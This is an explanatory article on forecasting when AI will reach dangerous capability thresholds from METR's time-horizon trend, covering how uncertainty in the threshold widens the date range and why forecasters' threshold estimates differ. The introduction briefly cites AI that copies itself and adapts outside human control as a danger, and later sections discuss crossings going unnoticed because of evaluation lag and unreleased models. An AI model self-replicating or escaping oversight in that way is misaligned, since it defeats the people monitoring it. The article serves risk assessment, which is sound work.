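# How uncertainty about a dangerous AI capability level widens forecasts of when AI will reach it

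## What goes into a forecast of a crossing date

Many forecasts of when artificial intelligence (AI) will become dangerous in a particular way use the same method. Researchers test successive AI systems, score each one, and plot the scores against time. A forecaster then chooses the score at which the danger begins and extends the trend to find the date when AI will reach it. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, mention, for example, AI that develops biological or nuclear weapons on its own, and AI that copies itself and adapts outside human control. Other forecasters consider a milestone that dangers might follow, such as an AI able to replace a company's programmers. The dates matter in practice because many leading developers have committed to choosing safeguards based on their systems' measured capabilities.

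The score is the *capability measure*. Its value for the best system today is the *current level*, $H_0$, and its value where the danger or milestone begins is the *threshold*, $H^*$. The *doubling time*, $D$, is the calendar time in which the measure doubles. The *crossing date* is the day the measure reaches the threshold. Tests of AI systems yield $H_0$ and $D$ but not $H^*$, so the crossing date can be very uncertain even when the trend is very smooth.

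### Constant factors and straight lines

A quantity that grows by a constant factor in each period takes as long to go from 1 to 2 as from 100 to 200. Suppose AI can handle one-hour tasks today and the doubling time is six months. It will handle two-hour tasks in six months, four-hour tasks in a year and sixteen-hour tasks in two years. On a chart with a linear scale, this growth looks almost flat for most of the period and then suddenly steep, and the early values are too small to read.

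A logarithmic scale cures this by spacing its marks according to ratios. The gap between one hour and two is as wide as the gap between 100 hours and 200. Each doubling therefore climbs the same height on the page, and since each doubling also takes the same time, the curve becomes a straight line. The steeper the line, the shorter the doubling time. In symbols, if $t$ is the time from today, then

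$$H(t) = H_0 \times 2^{t/D}$$

and taking logarithms to base 2 on both sides gives

$$\log_2 H(t) = \log_2 H_0 + \frac{t}{D}$$

which is the equation of a line with slope $1/D$. A logarithm to base 2 simply counts doublings: $\log_2 8$ is 3, because three doublings turn 1 into 8. A factor of ten, or one *order of magnitude*, comes to about 3.32 doublings.

To find the crossing date, put the threshold $H^*$ in place of $H(t)$ and solve for $t$:

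$$\text{crossing date} = \text{today} + D \times \log_2\left(\frac{H^*}{H_0}\right)$$

The logarithm on the right is the number of *doublings remaining*, $N$. The forecast is $N$ times the number of months per doubling. Because $N$ depends only on the ratio of the threshold to the current level, both levels can be in hours, weeks or any other unit, provided they use the same one.

### How METR measures a time horizon

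The formula needs a capability measure for which "twice as much" means something. Exam scores don't work, because a score of 80% can't double. Kwa and West work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They and their colleagues proposed measuring capability by *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that an AI is predicted to complete at a stated success rate.

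Measuring it starts with a collection of tasks. The original had 170, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer could score them all. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four file names belongs to a shell script. A mid-length task, which takes 56 minutes, is to write a program that converts data from one format to another by working out the rules from examples. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a financial back-testing tool run thirty times faster without breaking it.

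Researchers then time people doing the tasks. Kwa and colleagues hired professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience and collected more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow attempt does not raise much. For 21 tasks without a usable human time, the researchers estimated the length themselves.

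Next the AI attempts the same tasks, about eight times each, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Success generally becomes rarer as tasks get longer. To turn the scatter of passes and fails into one number, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here falls from near certainty on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. METR (2026) sets out the model in a form that reduces to

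$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $p$ is the predicted chance of success, $t$ is now the human time for the task, and $h$ and $\beta$ are two numbers that the fitting procedure chooses separately for each AI. When $t$ equals $h$, the fraction is one half whatever $\beta$ may be. So $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The other number, $\beta$, says how sharply success falls off as tasks lengthen, and the 80% horizon depends on it:

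$$80\%\ \text{horizon} = h \times \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, an AI with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of three hours and still has a one-in-three chance at a 24-hour task. Among the systems in the 2025 paper, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, which corresponds to a $\beta$ between roughly 0.8 and 1. A threshold stated as a horizon length is therefore ambiguous unless it also specifies the success rate. METR's headline figures are 50% horizons.

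The last step is to plot each AI's horizon, on a logarithmic scale, against its release date and fit a straight line to the points. The slope of that line gives the doubling time.

### What the time horizon does not measure

The hours in a time horizon measure how difficult a task is, so a horizon of eight hours does not mean that the AI can work unattended for eight hours. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share them out.

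A horizon also doesn't show how likely an AI is to succeed at any particular task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% success rate therefore comes partly from a division between tasks that suit the AI and tasks that don't.

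The human times behind these horizons also need careful interpretation, because METR times people who are new to each task, as a new hire or a freelancer would be. When Kwa and colleagues tested real problems from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the AI's results fitted the contractors' times. An eight-hour horizon therefore implies much less work than an experienced employee does in a day.

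A forecast also depends on the choice of subject, because horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude. A later METR note on the 2025 paper's limitations, by one of its main authors, put horizons for operating a computer by sight at 40 to 100 times below those for software, partly because the models see poorly. Tasks that a computer can mark are also a special sort of work, and companies train their models intensively on them. METR's November 2026 update therefore added work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one exercise AI models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecaster concerned with a danger that depends on this kind of judgment cannot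 simply use the software trend.

Equal distances on the logarithmic scale are equal multiples of human time, but they may not be equal steps in difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that they were. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for the AIs hardly rose with human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten. Outside that range, the relation on the logarithmic scale was close to a straight line. This is moderately reassuring for forecasts because the best systems passed the flat stretch some time ago, but it provides little evidence about tasks longer than any in the collection.

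### Three doubling times and the latest level

The March 2025 paper covered models released from 2019 to 2025. The horizon grew from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, a factor of 3,300, or a little under twelve doublings in about six years. The line through all the leading models gave a doubling time of 207 days (about 7 months), which multiplies the horizon by 3.4 every year.

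In January 2026 METR published new estimates from a larger collection of 228 tasks. For models released from 2023 on, the doubling time was 131 days, or about 4.3 months, which is growth by a factor of nearly seven a year. The difference between this figure and the earlier one doesn't show that progress sped up by more than half between the two publications, because the new figure covers a later period and uses a different set of tasks. Over the whole period since 2019, the doubling time was still 196 days. Starting the line in 2023 would have reduced it to 165 days even with the old tasks, and the new tasks account for the rest of the fall to 131.

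METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in March 2026, and by May it was warning that its tasks could not give reliable readings above 16 hours. The update of November 20, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the update's main results, citing the news site The Information. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about one work-week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

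Measurements of AI's current capability level and its pace of growth both contain error, but the level is measured less reliably. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, while the time horizons themselves were less robust.

### A worked case

The formula needs human working time in fixed units. A work-week is 40 hours, a work-month about 167 hours, and a work-year 2,000 hours, or twelve work-months. These units count only hours on the job, so a work-month is much shorter than the roughly 720 hours in a calendar month.

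Take one work-month as the threshold. Kwa and colleagues used the same target for their own extrapolation, so there is an earlier forecast to compare. The current level is one work-week, which the calculation treats as a 50% horizon, and the doubling time is 3.6 months. The number of doublings remaining is

$$N = \log_2\left(\frac{167}{40}\right) = \log_2 4.175 \approx 2.06$$

and 2.06 doublings at 3.6 months each come to 7.4 months. Counting from November 20, 2026, the crossing date falls at the beginning of July 2027. One can check this without logarithms. The horizon goes from 40 hours to 80 in early March and to 160 in late June, and the last seven hours take about another week. (Strictly, the clock should start on the day of GPT-6 Astra's release, since METR dates each model that way, and this would bring the crossing forward a little.)

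In March 2025, the paper's extrapolation put the same event between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The new date is about a year before the start of that range. Both forecasts use a threshold of 167 hours, so the difference comes entirely from the measured inputs. The new forecast uses a shorter doubling time and a higher starting level than the old trend would have reached by now.

The 167-hour threshold was simply chosen. A month is a convenient unit of human work, long enough to cover a substantial software project, but none of METR's tests of AI shows that a danger begins at a month, a week, or ten years. Someone worried about a particular harm would have to estimate the corresponding horizon another way and use it in the formula in place of 167, along with its uncertainty.

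## How an uncertain threshold becomes an uncertain date

Suppose someone estimates that a particular danger begins when AI has a horizon somewhere between 100 and 1,000 hours. Suppose also that everything else is certain. The best AI has a 50% horizon of exactly 40 hours on November 20, 2026, and that horizon will double exactly every 3.6 months. Nobody knows a trend that well, but assuming it here shows how much uncertainty the threshold causes by itself.

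The horizon then reaches 100 hours in April 2027 and 1,000 hours in April 2028. The crossing date is uncertain by a year even though the trend contains no error.

### The rule for ranges

Call the two ends of the range $H_{\text{low}}$ and $H_{\text{high}}$, and the ratio between them $R$. Subtracting the earlier crossing date from the later one gives

$$D \log_2\left(\frac{H_{\text{high}}}{H_0}\right) - D \log_2\left(\frac{H_{\text{low}}}{H_0}\right) = D \log_2\left(\frac{H_{\text{high}}}{H_{\text{low}}}\right) = D \log_2 R$$

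The current level $H_0$ cancels, so the width of the date range depends only on the doubling time and the ratio of the upper threshold to the lower one. If the danger begins between 1,000 and 10,000 hours, the date range runs from April 2028 to April 2029. That is again one year, even though this threshold range is 9,000 hours wide and the earlier one was 900.

The table applies the rule to the doubling times from METR's estimates of March 2025, January 2026 and November 2026.

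| Highest threshold ÷ lowest | Doublings | Date range at D = 7 months | At D = 4.3 months | At D = 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 7 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| 10 | 3.32 | 23 months | 14 months | 12 months |
| 100 | 6.64 | 47 months | 29 months | 24 months |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 70 months | 43 months | 36 months |

Each tenfold increase in the threshold from one row to the next adds the same number of months. At the current pace, even a forecaster who is unsure of the threshold by a factor of 1,000 gets a date range of only three years.

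METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the post that announced the first time-horizon results, notes that if the measurements were off by a factor of ten, the arrival time would change by only around two years. This is one of the entries in the table, and METR concluded that its forecasts were relatively robust. An equal error in the threshold would have the same effect, because the formula contains only the ratio between the threshold and the measured level.

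Whether two years is a small error depends on how far off the event is. In 2025 the central estimate of Kwa and colleagues for a one-month horizon was mid-2029, more than four years away. On the trend assumed here, the same horizon is 7.4 months away, and a factor of ten is worth 12 months. Dividing the width of the date range by the wait until the crossing gives

$$\frac{D \log_2 R}{D \times N} = \frac{\log_2 R}{N}$$

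and the doubling time has disappeared. Faster progress shortens the wait and the date range in the same proportion, so it doesn't make a forecast any more precise relative to the time left. What has changed since 2025 is $N$. Only about two doublings separate a work-week from a work-month, and a tenfold range is more than three doublings wide.

The rule also gives the uncertainty added by a loose definition. If a threshold doesn't specify a success rate, the factor of four to six between the 50% and 80% horizons adds 2 to 2.6 doublings of uncertainty, or seven to nine months at the current pace. A forecaster can remove that uncertainty by stating the success rate in the definition.

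The claim that this holds wherever the range lies assumes that the trend is straight. If there were another flat stretch in difficulty somewhere above 40 hours, like the one Fithian found among short tasks, AI would cross part of a threshold range faster than the table implies, while a steep stretch would slow it down.

### "An order of magnitude" and "an order of magnitude either way"

Uncertainty stated in orders of magnitude is easy to misread, and the mistake can double or halve the range of forecast dates. "The threshold is somewhere within one order of magnitude" describes a range such as 100 to 1,000 hours, whose ends differ by a factor of 10. "The threshold is 167 hours, give or take an order of magnitude" describes a range from 16.7 to 1,670 hours, whose ends differ by a factor of 100. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the first range spans 12 months of dates and the second spans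 24.

In general, a threshold that is uncertain by a factor of $k$ in either direction gives a date range of $2D\log_2 k$. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human task times, as large as the usual spread between people, would move METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or 1.2 doublings. If a threshold were uncertain by the same factor, the crossing date would be uncertain by 4.3 months on each side, or nearly nine months in total.

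A range for the threshold also needs a probability, because two forecasters can give the same range and mean different things by it. One might mean an 80% interval, which leaves a 10% chance that the threshold lies below it and a 10% chance that it lies above, while the other might mean a range that covers every possibility they consider serious.

### The chance of having crossed by a given date

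A range gives the earliest and latest dates but not how likely the crossing is at any point between them. For that, the forecaster needs a probability for each possible threshold, and can then use an identity that holds for every distribution:

$$P(\text{crossed by time } t) = P(H^* \le H(t))$$

The left side is the chance that AI has crossed the threshold by time $t$, and the right side is the chance that the threshold is no higher than the level the trend has reached by then. They are equal because they describe the same event. This holds for any trend in which the measure never falls, not just an exponential one.

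On the assumed trend, the horizon will be about 520 hours, or thirteen work-weeks, by the end of 2027. The chance that AI will have become dangerous by then is therefore the chance that the danger begins at a horizon of 520 hours or less. Someone who studies the trend can supply the 520-hour figure without knowing anything about the danger, and a specialist in the danger can then try to estimate that chance without any opinion about how fast AI is improving.

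Each percentile of the threshold, including the median, gives the same percentile of the crossing date. If there is a 10% chance that the threshold is below 200 hours, there is a 10% chance that AI crosses it before the day the horizon reaches 200 hours.

Many forecasters describe an uncertain threshold with a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the threshold follows the familiar bell-shaped normal curve. It is a natural choice for a number that comes from multiplying several rough estimates together, since taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and sums of independent errors tend towards a normal curve. Suppose that $\log_2 H^*$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the latter in doublings. The time until the crossing is

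$$T = D \times (\log_2 H^* - \log_2 H_0)$$

We get $T$ by subtracting a constant from a normally distributed quantity and multiplying the result by another constant. Shifting and scaling a normal distribution gives another normal distribution, so $T$ is also normal, with mean $D(\mu - \log_2 H_0)$ and standard deviation $D\sigma$.

Suppose the median threshold is 2,000 hours (one work-year), with an 80% interval from 200 to 20,000 hours. Each end of the interval is a factor of 10, or 3.32 doublings, from the median. An 80% interval of a normal curve extends 1.28 standard deviations on each side, so $\sigma$ is 3.32 divided by 1.28, or about 2.6 doublings. The median crossing date is the end of July 2028, with a standard deviation of a little over nine months and an 80% interval from the end of July 2027 to the end of July 2029. The date interval extends a year on each side of the median,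 even though the threshold interval extends 1,800 hours below its median and 18,000 above. The chance of a crossing by the end of 2027 is 23%.

Percentiles of the threshold convert directly into percentiles of the date, but the average threshold does not convert into the average date. The average of this lognormal threshold is about 10,000 hours, five times the median, because a few very high possible values pull it up. Putting 10,000 hours into the formula gives a date in April 2029, more than eight months after the true average date. It is safer to average the dates or, equivalently, the logarithms of the thresholds.

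The choice of distribution can matter as much as the ends of the range. Suppose a forecaster will say only that the threshold is between 40 and 4,000 hours, a range of 6.64 doublings that the trend takes two years to cross. If every doubling is equally likely, each has a probability of about 15%, the median threshold is 400 hours, and the median date is November 2027. If every hour is equally likely instead, the last doubling, from 2,000 to 4,000 hours, has slightly more than half of the probability because it contains slightly more than half of the hours, and the median date moves to August 2028. Equal chances per doubling usually make more sense for someone who is unsure even of the order of magnitude, because equal chances per hour would imply near certainty that the threshold is in the high hundreds or thousands.

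### Indexes that grow in a straight line

Not every capability measure doubles. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises by a roughly constant number of points each year. An index like this behaves as though someone had already taken the logarithm: equal steps up the scale take equal times. The forecaster therefore states the threshold range as a difference in points, not as a ratio, and divides by the pace:

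$$\text{width of date range} = \frac{\text{width of threshold range in points}}{\text{points gained per year}}$$

A threshold that is normally distributed in points gives a normally distributed date directly, with no lognormal step.

Epoch AI found that the leading models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI put the pace at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A 15-point range of thresholds therefore spans nearly two years of progress at the old pace and about one year at the newer one.

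Anthropic computes its own version of the index, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a graph of the company's scores. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of notes on the forum LessWrong, took a trend of 29 points a year from this graph and made the same conversion on a small scale. Certain pairs of models were 1.6 to 1.7 points apart, which is about three weeks of progress. At that rate a 15-point range shrinks to about half a year. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had risen 1.9-fold since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), so the company's earlier pace was about 15 points a year, and the same range would then have taken a full year. (The similarity to Epoch's figure may be a coincidence. The two indexes are separate,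 and a point on one need not equal a point on the other.)

Again, the faster pace halves the range in months without telling anyone more about the threshold. The doubt is still 15 points wide.

### When AI passes a level and the danger does not appear

So far the threshold distribution has stayed fixed, but in practice it should change as AI improves, because reaching each new level is also a test of where the threshold is. If AI reaches 80 hours and the danger hasn't appeared, the threshold is not between 40 and 80 hours, and the probability assigned to that range has to move to higher levels.

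Return to the range from 40 to 4,000 hours, with equal chances for each of its 6.64 doublings. The chance of crossing during the first doubling is 1 in 6.64, or 15%. Now let a year go by, so that the horizon reaches 400 hours, and suppose that the danger still has not appeared. Half the range has gone. The remaining 3.32 doublings are still equally likely, so the chance of crossing in the next one is 1 in 3.32, or 30%. If the whole range is $L$ doublings wide and AI has safely passed $k$ of them, the chance for the next doubling is

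$$\frac{1}{L-k}$$

as long as at least one doubling remains. With two left, it is 50%.

The median forecast date also keeps slipping, which can look like a failure. At the start it was November 2027. When that month arrives and AI has not reached the dangerous level, covering half of the remaining range will take another six months, so the new median is May 2028. But the expected wait has fallen from a year to six months, and the chance of crossing the threshold in the next 3.6 months has doubled.

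The lognormal threshold from earlier behaves similarly. Its median is 2,000 hours, and today the chance that AI will cross it during the next doubling is only about 2%. If AI reaches 2,000 hours without crossing it, the chance of crossing it during the next doubling is 30%.

When a range for the threshold begins below the current capability level, forecasters should already have started updating it. For example, a threshold estimated at 167 hours, give or take a factor of ten, could have been as low as 16.7 hours, which the assumed trend passed in early July 2026. If the danger would have been obvious by now, forecasters can rule out thresholds below the current level of 40 hours. If each doubling within the range is equally likely to contain the threshold, this raises the median threshold from 167 hours to about 258 and moves the median date from the beginning of July 2027 to September.

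All of this assumes that the danger begins somewhere in the range. But AI might be able to reach any horizon on software tasks without becoming dangerous in the respect at issue, in which case the measure is the wrong one. If that possibility has a 50% chance and the other 50% is spread evenly over the same 6.64 doublings, the chance of crossing the threshold in the first doubling is 7.5%. If AI gets through half the range without crossing it, the chance for the next doubling is 10%, and when only one doubling is left it is 13%. The risk climbs slowly because each level AI reaches safely is also evidence that the measure doesn't track the danger. The probability that it doesn't rises from 50% to 67% and then to 87%. So whether a long period without danger should make people more worried about the next doubling or less worried in general depends mostly on how sure they were at the start that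 the threshold was on this scale.

### If nobody notices the crossing

The updating above also assumes that people would know if AI had crossed the threshold. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that nobody would notice a crossing, and that AI has covered half the range from 40 to 4,000 hours with no sign of danger. Before considering the evidence, there is a 50% chance that the threshold lies in the half already covered. Half of those cases would have produced a sign, and none has appeared, so we can rule out 25 percentage points. Of the remaining 75, 25 are cases where AI has crossed the threshold unnoticed and 50 are cases where it has yet to cross. The chance that AI has already crossed is therefore one in three, and the chance that it will cross in the next doubling is 20%, compared with 30% if crossings are always noticed. If a crossing would never be noticed, the absence of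 signs is no evidence, so the chance that AI has already crossed remains 50%.

The lower figure for the next doubling is no comfort, since the missing probability has moved into the past.

A crossing can be hard to see when the threshold marks an ability, because an ability can exist for a long time before anyone uses it. Kwa and colleagues could not rule out that an AI with a one-month horizon would be able to cause catastrophic harm, but the absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence that AI lacks that ability. Tests are better evidence, but they come late and don't cover every model. METR needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model, sometimes publishes much later, and warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable systems. At one point in 2026, the list had no horizon for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. Kinniment and colleagues used longer tasks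 in the November update, but they still wrote in its title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Outsiders also cannot test a model that a company keeps to itself. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the results from Anthropic's public models alone could reflect a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, and that a lasting acceleration becomes clear only when the scores of its unreleased models are included. Even in the published assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

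In the same episode, AI may have crossed a threshold before anyone announced it. Anthropic's safety policy counts progress as "dramatically accelerated" if AI capabilities are advancing, or the company expects them to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In early November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's findings that the company seemed to have already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment, which required access to internal data and ran from August 12 to October 29. Over those eleven weeks, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would grow by more than 60%.

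This kind of delay limits which thresholds anyone can rule out. If a crossing takes $\ell$ months to come to light, then seeing no danger today rules out only thresholds at levels AI had reached $\ell$ months ago, and the latest $\ell/D$ doublings remain untested. With a six-month delay and a doubling time of seven months, the untested range spans a factor of 1.8. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it spans a factor of 3.2, so at a current level of 40 hours, seeing no danger would rule out thresholds only up to about 13 hours.

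## Why estimates of the threshold differ so widely

The calculations above used round numbers for the threshold ranges to keep the arithmetic easy. Forecasters who estimate a real threshold tend to give wider ranges, and two people who agree on the milestone can put the threshold at very different levels. The best-documented case comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and several co-authors published in April 2025. In the accompanying *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) predicted when a leading AI company would first have a *superhuman coder*.

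The definition is fairly strict. A company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it has human research engineers. On average, each copy must finish the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. These tasks include writing the code for an experiment, but not deciding which experiment to run. There would be borderline cases, but people inside the company could probably tell whether they had such a system.

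One of the two forecasting methods extends METR's trend until it reaches the horizon that a superhuman coder needs, so each forecaster had to estimate that horizon. Lifland's median was 10 work-years, with an 80% interval from one work-month to 1,200 work-years. Nikola Jurkovic's median was 1.5 work-months, with an 80% interval from 16 hours to 4,000 hours (two work-years). The medians differ by a factor of 80, or 6.3 doublings. Lifland's interval spans 13.8 doublings and Jurkovic's spans 8. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, these intervals spread the possible dates over about four years and two and a half years, respectively.

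Both forecasters had the same METR data, and AI progress since then has not shown whose estimate of the threshold is right. Both estimates are 80% horizons, meaning the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. If the 80% horizon is still four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, today's best AI has an 80% horizon of 7 to 10 hours, below even the bottom of Jurkovic's range.

### From six months of real work to ten years of test tasks

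Lifland first estimated how long a real company project the AI must be able to complete, measured by the time the best engineers would need if they had strong incentives. He estimated six months, with an 80% interval from one week to 12 years. He reasoned that an AI that fairly consistently completes six-month tasks should be able to automate large coding projects, while the ability to complete only tasks shorter than a week seemed very unlikely to be enough. The interval for this first estimate already spans a factor of 600, or 9.2 doublings.

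Lifland also had to choose a success rate. If the AI's skills were as well rounded as those of the best engineers, a rate somewhat below 50% would be enough. One reason is that METR computes task lengths only from people who succeeded, so the typical person would often fail to match them. Today's AIs are much more uneven, and a decent average can hide kinds of work at which they nearly always fail, so for them he would have wanted 90% or more. He expected an AI close to the milestone to be better rounded and chose 80%, which METR conveniently reports. The 50% horizon is four to six times as long as the 80% horizon, so requiring 10 years at 80% success is the same as requiring 40 to 60 years at 50%.

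Lifland then converted the requirement from real work to METR's tasks, because METR measures its trend on those. One reason he raised the requirement was that METR's tasks leave out some of the difficulties of real projects. He guessed that the most important was poor feedback. A test task comes with a way of scoring the result, but an engineer on a real project may work for weeks before learning whether a design was sound. An AI could therefore reach a six-month horizon on test tasks and still fail at six-month projects.

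His other reason was that METR's human completion times came from testers who were competent but not the best in the world, and not always experts in the task at hand. They were also new to the task. On METR's own code, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as staff, and at that ratio a job that takes an insider one month would count as a task of 5 to 18 months. Lifland thought this effect would shrink on long tasks, because a newcomer who spends months on a project has time to learn it.

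He saw one reason to lower the requirement: some of METR's scoring rules are stricter than real life, which makes those tasks harder than the work they represent. On balance, he raised the median from six months to 10 years, a factor of 20. The low end of the interval rose about fourfold and the high end 100-fold.

These changes imply a great deal of doubt about the conversion itself. Suppose that the error in the first estimate and the error in the conversion are independent. The widths of their intervals then combine like the two short sides of a right triangle, so the width of the interval for the conversion factor is

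$$\sqrt{13.8^2 - 9.2^2} \approx 10.3 \text{ doublings}$$

This interval is centered on 20 and runs from about 0.6 to 700. The low end would mean that METR's tasks are harder than real work, while the high end would mean that an AI needs a 350-year horizon on those tasks before it can manage a six-month project. So Lifland was at least as unsure about how the tests relate to real work as about how much real work the milestone demands. He granted that 1,200 years sounds high but thought it plausible that the gaps between METR's tasks and the real world were very big.

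### Why Jurkovic's figure was lower

Jurkovic started from how people score on METR's scale. The human testers also fail some tasks, and fail more often as the tasks get longer. Scored the way METR scores an AI, they have a time horizon of only around 90 minutes. An AI that matches this might already outperform people at many coding tasks, and a required horizon of centuries looks absurd by comparison. Jurkovic took 10 years as a sensible upper bound on the length of tasks the AI would have to do. He thought an AI with a one-month horizon, as METR defines it, could probably automate large parts of AI research with a little input from colleagues.

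The 90-minute figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it probably understates what engineers can do at work. METR leaves failed human attempts out of its task lengths because testers often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. An employee who needs another day can also usually take it. Jurkovic's remark about a one-month horizon concerns automating large parts of the research with some help, which is a lower bar than matching the whole engineering staff, as the definition requires. Still, he has a good point against the very high estimates, since hardly any engineer works alone on a ten-year task. A company's code comes from many shorter jobs, and an AI that could do all of them, including the planning that connects them, might not need a horizon much longer than the longest job.

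Much of the disagreement was about what else the horizon had to account for. In the forecast's second method, the horizon covers only clearly specified projects with automatic tests of the code, and Lifland and Jurkovic both gave an interval of 8 to 1,000 hours. They treated huge codebases, vague instructions and missing feedback as separate gaps, and estimated how many months of progress at the 2024 pace each would take to close.

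Forecasters also disagreed about the size of the gaps. For the gap in working without ready-made feedback, Lifland's median was 6 months (80% interval 0.8 to 45), Jurkovic's was 3 months (0.5 to 18), and professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch estimated 18 months (1.7 to 58). Jurkovic had a little evidence, since AIs' best success rates on METR's messier tasks matched those they had reached on its tidier tasks 7 to 15 months earlier. But he had to guess how much of that lag would remain by the time AI could handle very long projects. Lifland later put significantly more weight on this second method because he found it useful to consider the gaps explicitly. Forecasters can reason about one gap at a time more easily than about 1,200 years of test tasks.

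### The automated coder and the 125-year horizon

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, released the *AI Futures Model*. Its main coding milestone is the *automated coder*, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. An AI qualifies if, placed in a present-day company with 5% of the company's computing power, it would be as productive on its own as the human coders would be without any AI. An automated coder doesn't need the thirtyfold speed of a superhuman coder, but Lifland and Jurkovic had treated speed as a separate step, so the horizons required for the two milestones are roughly comparable.

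Lifland's median for the new milestone was about 125 years, more than twelve times his figure for the old one. Kokotajlo's was three years, which he cut to one in April 2026. Both medians are for what *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) calls the "80% time horizon requirement". Years in the table are work-years.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Median required horizon (80% success) | In hours |
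|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 1.5 months | 250 |
| Kokotajlo, December 2025 | Automated coder | 3 years | 6,000 |
| Lifland, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 10 years | 20,000 |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated coder | 125 years | 250,000 |

The highest median estimate is 1,000 times the lowest, or about ten doublings, even though the forecasters know one another's arguments and two of them built the model together.

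In the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the announcement as posted on the forum LessWrong, Thomas Kwa of METR called both of the newer figures, 3 years and 125 years, "complete overkill". Kokotajlo agreed about the 125 years and said this was a big part of why he had set his own figure lower. But Kwa had a somewhat easier milestone in mind, the point at which AI does enough of the coding that experiments and *research taste*, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, become the main limits on progress. A company would probably reach that point well before it could do without its last programmer.

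Another commenter defended the long horizons as an allowance for tacit knowledge, meaning what experienced staff know but have never written down. METR's self-contained tasks hardly test for it, so a forecaster can require a much longer horizon on those tasks and hope that an AI that reaches it could also handle the rest of the job. Lifland made the same kind of adjustment in going from six months to ten years, and there is no obvious limit to how large such an adjustment should be.

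No one could check such a number against real tasks, either. METR's longest tasks at the time took people roughly 16 hours, and the AI Futures Model assumes a hypothetical extension of them to far greater lengths. Kwa pointed out in METR's January 2026 note that this extension can take more than one form. METR's tasks were all self-contained, whereas most months-long work involves collaboration. A three-year horizon might mean that an AI can replace someone on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole project without feedback. Forecasters who assume no feedback should name a shorter horizon than those who assume the usual feedback, even if they expect the same AI to be good enough.

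### Whether any finite horizon is enough

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does.

The difficulty follows from what Kokotajlo called the natural interpretation of a horizon. An AI has a horizon of length $X$ if an employer is better off hiring a person for coding tasks much longer than $X$ and using the AI for tasks much shorter than $X$. But an automated coder is an AI that a company would choose over all its programmers. If a person is not the better choice at any task length, the horizon is infinite, and a trend with a constant doubling time never reaches it. A forecaster who accepts this interpretation must either assume that the trend will bend upwards or use another measure.

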